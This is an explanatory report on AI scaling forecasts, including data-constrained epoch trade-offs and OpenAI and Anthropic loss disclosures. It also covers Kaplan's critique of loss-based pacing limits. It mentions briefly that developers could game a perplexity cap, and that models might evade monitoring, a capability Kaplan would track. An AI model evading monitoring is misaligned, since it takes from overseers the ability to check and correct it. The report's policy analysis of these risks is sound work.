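Epoch AI calculated with the 2022 loss formula that enlarging the model without adding text can lower the loss by as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute would under balanced scaling. The gains then level off because a larger model reduces the size term but not the text term. With the corrected constants, each term is about 0.011 nats at 300 trillion tokens and the best model size, so enlarging the model can at most halve the loss above the floor. Halving it by scaling the model and text together would take about 49 times the compute.

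The alternative is to repeat the text, and forecasts for this case differ. Suppose a developer has 10^27 FLOPs and 10 trillion unique tokens. Parameters times epochs must then equal about 17 trillion. The table shows the best split between parameters and epochs under four rules. The middle two rows assume that both exponents in the loss formula are 0.35 and that the best ratio for fresh text is 20 tokens per parameter.

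| Rule | Parameters | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla ratio, counting repeats as fresh text | 2.9 trillion | 5.8 |
| 2023 formula, which discounts extra parameters and repeats | 2.2 trillion | 7.5 |
| 2023 formula without the discount on parameters | 3.3 trillion | 5 |
| Lovelace and colleagues' four-constant penalty (2026) | 17 trillion | 1 |

The first three differ by a factor of 1.5 in size. The second and third differ because of the discount on parameters, which almost disappeared when Lovelace and colleagues refitted the 2023 data.

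The last answer comes from extrapolating a penalty measured on models of up to a billion parameters and corpora of up to 6 billion tokens. In that formula, the penalty rises faster with model size than it falls with corpus size. At 0.83 parameters per unique token, the penalty for a second epoch is 0.003 nats when the corpus has 250 million tokens and 0.59 nats when it has 10 trillion. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the whole text term at 10 trillion tokens is less than 0.04 nats, so a second epoch could never reduce the loss by more than its penalty. When Chai and Xiong enlarged model and corpus together, they found the opposite trend, and repetition did less damage to the larger models. The 17 trillion figure is therefore better read as a sign that the formula is being used outside its valid range than as a forecast.

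Vegesna and colleagues' forecast for 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOPs is larger still, at about 1.75 quadrillion parameters, because their formula assumes strong weight decay and ensembles. Under the 2023 formula, the useful size for the same corpus is at most about 1.6 trillion parameters, regardless of compute. This thousandfold gap comes almost entirely from the formulas' different assumptions about model size beyond the range of their data.

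### Loss measurements from OpenAI and Anthropic

A forecast of model size matters only if larger pre-training runs still produce better models. Developers had long kept the relevant measurements secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published loss figures for OpenAI's models, measured before reinforcement learning. He wants developers to compare such figures and to agree on safety limits based partly on them.

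According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity, or loss in nats per token, of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are far below the values of around 2 for web text because the test text is OpenAI's own code, which is more predictable.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, the loss would reach that range in five or six months at the new rate and in about three years at the old one.

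Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training. It also questions the measurements, because OpenAI changed its tokeniser with GPT-4o, which can shift the loss per token without any change in quality, and acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden bend in the curve could be an artefact of measurement, though the post's author doubts it.

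The more serious problem for forecasting is that OpenAI plotted loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as evidence that pre-training is still worthwhile, but would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOPs. Without the FLOP counts, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the recent fall in loss came from more compute and how much from better methods or text.

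Anthropic's figures suggest that compute is only part of the explanation. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling study, responded to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that an unreleased model from November 2026 has a much lower loss than its predecessors. It also quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, and many far less. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run below 10^26 FLOPs would have at most 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, about a third of the forecast for 10^27.

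### Why loss alone is not enough

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but gives three reasons why a limit on AI development shouldn't rest on it alone. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, lists them.

Loss doesn't capture the capabilities that reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. A forecast based on 6ND has the same limitation, since it predicts only the loss after pre-training.

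Developers could also easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch something so crude but might miss subtler versions, such as odd tokeniser changes.

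Kaplan's third concern is that a cap on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways people don't intend. Besides loss, he would track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Better text and better models

The same number of FLOPs trains a better model each year, so a forecast in FLOPs also needs a date. Patel and Han measured this improvement by training models with combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOPs. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the collections from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. Because the training text differed, they compared the models by their average score on ten tests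 instead of by loss.

At 10^19 FLOPs, better text helped as much as 12.0 times the compute, and better models helped as much as 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were mostly independent, which implies a combined gain equivalent to about 44 times the compute.

Patel and Han did not measure how these gains change the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but the loss formula shows how large the effect could be. If α and β are equal, the lowest loss above the floor is proportional to √(AB)/C^(α/2), and the best ratio is (B/A)^(1/α). If better text reduced only B, the constant in the text term, a 12-fold gain in efficiency would lower the best ratio by the same factor, from 20 to 1.7. If better models reduced only A, the constant in the size term, a 3.7-fold gain would raise it from 20 to 74. Improvements that reduced A and B by the same factor would leave it at 20. A ratio fitted on 2022 text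 can therefore be far from the best ratio for newer text or models, even if the fit was perfect.

The results may not carry over to large runs. Patel and Han argue that small models gain most from filtered text because they have little capacity to waste, while a large model may do better on more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering also shrinks the corpus, which forces more epochs. They also think 3.7 understates the value of model research, much of which went into making very large runs possible. They didn't test synthetic text, which might extend the supply.

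A more recent comparison suggests that the gains extend beyond small scale. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company, which builds coding models, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times fewer FLOPs, measured by bits per byte on text held out of training. Its advantage ranged from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems, and Magic had chosen to give less weight to subjects such as local news and sport. Even a forecaster who predicts compute correctly therefore can't tell much about a model's quality without also knowing the training recipe, the training text and the subject being tested.
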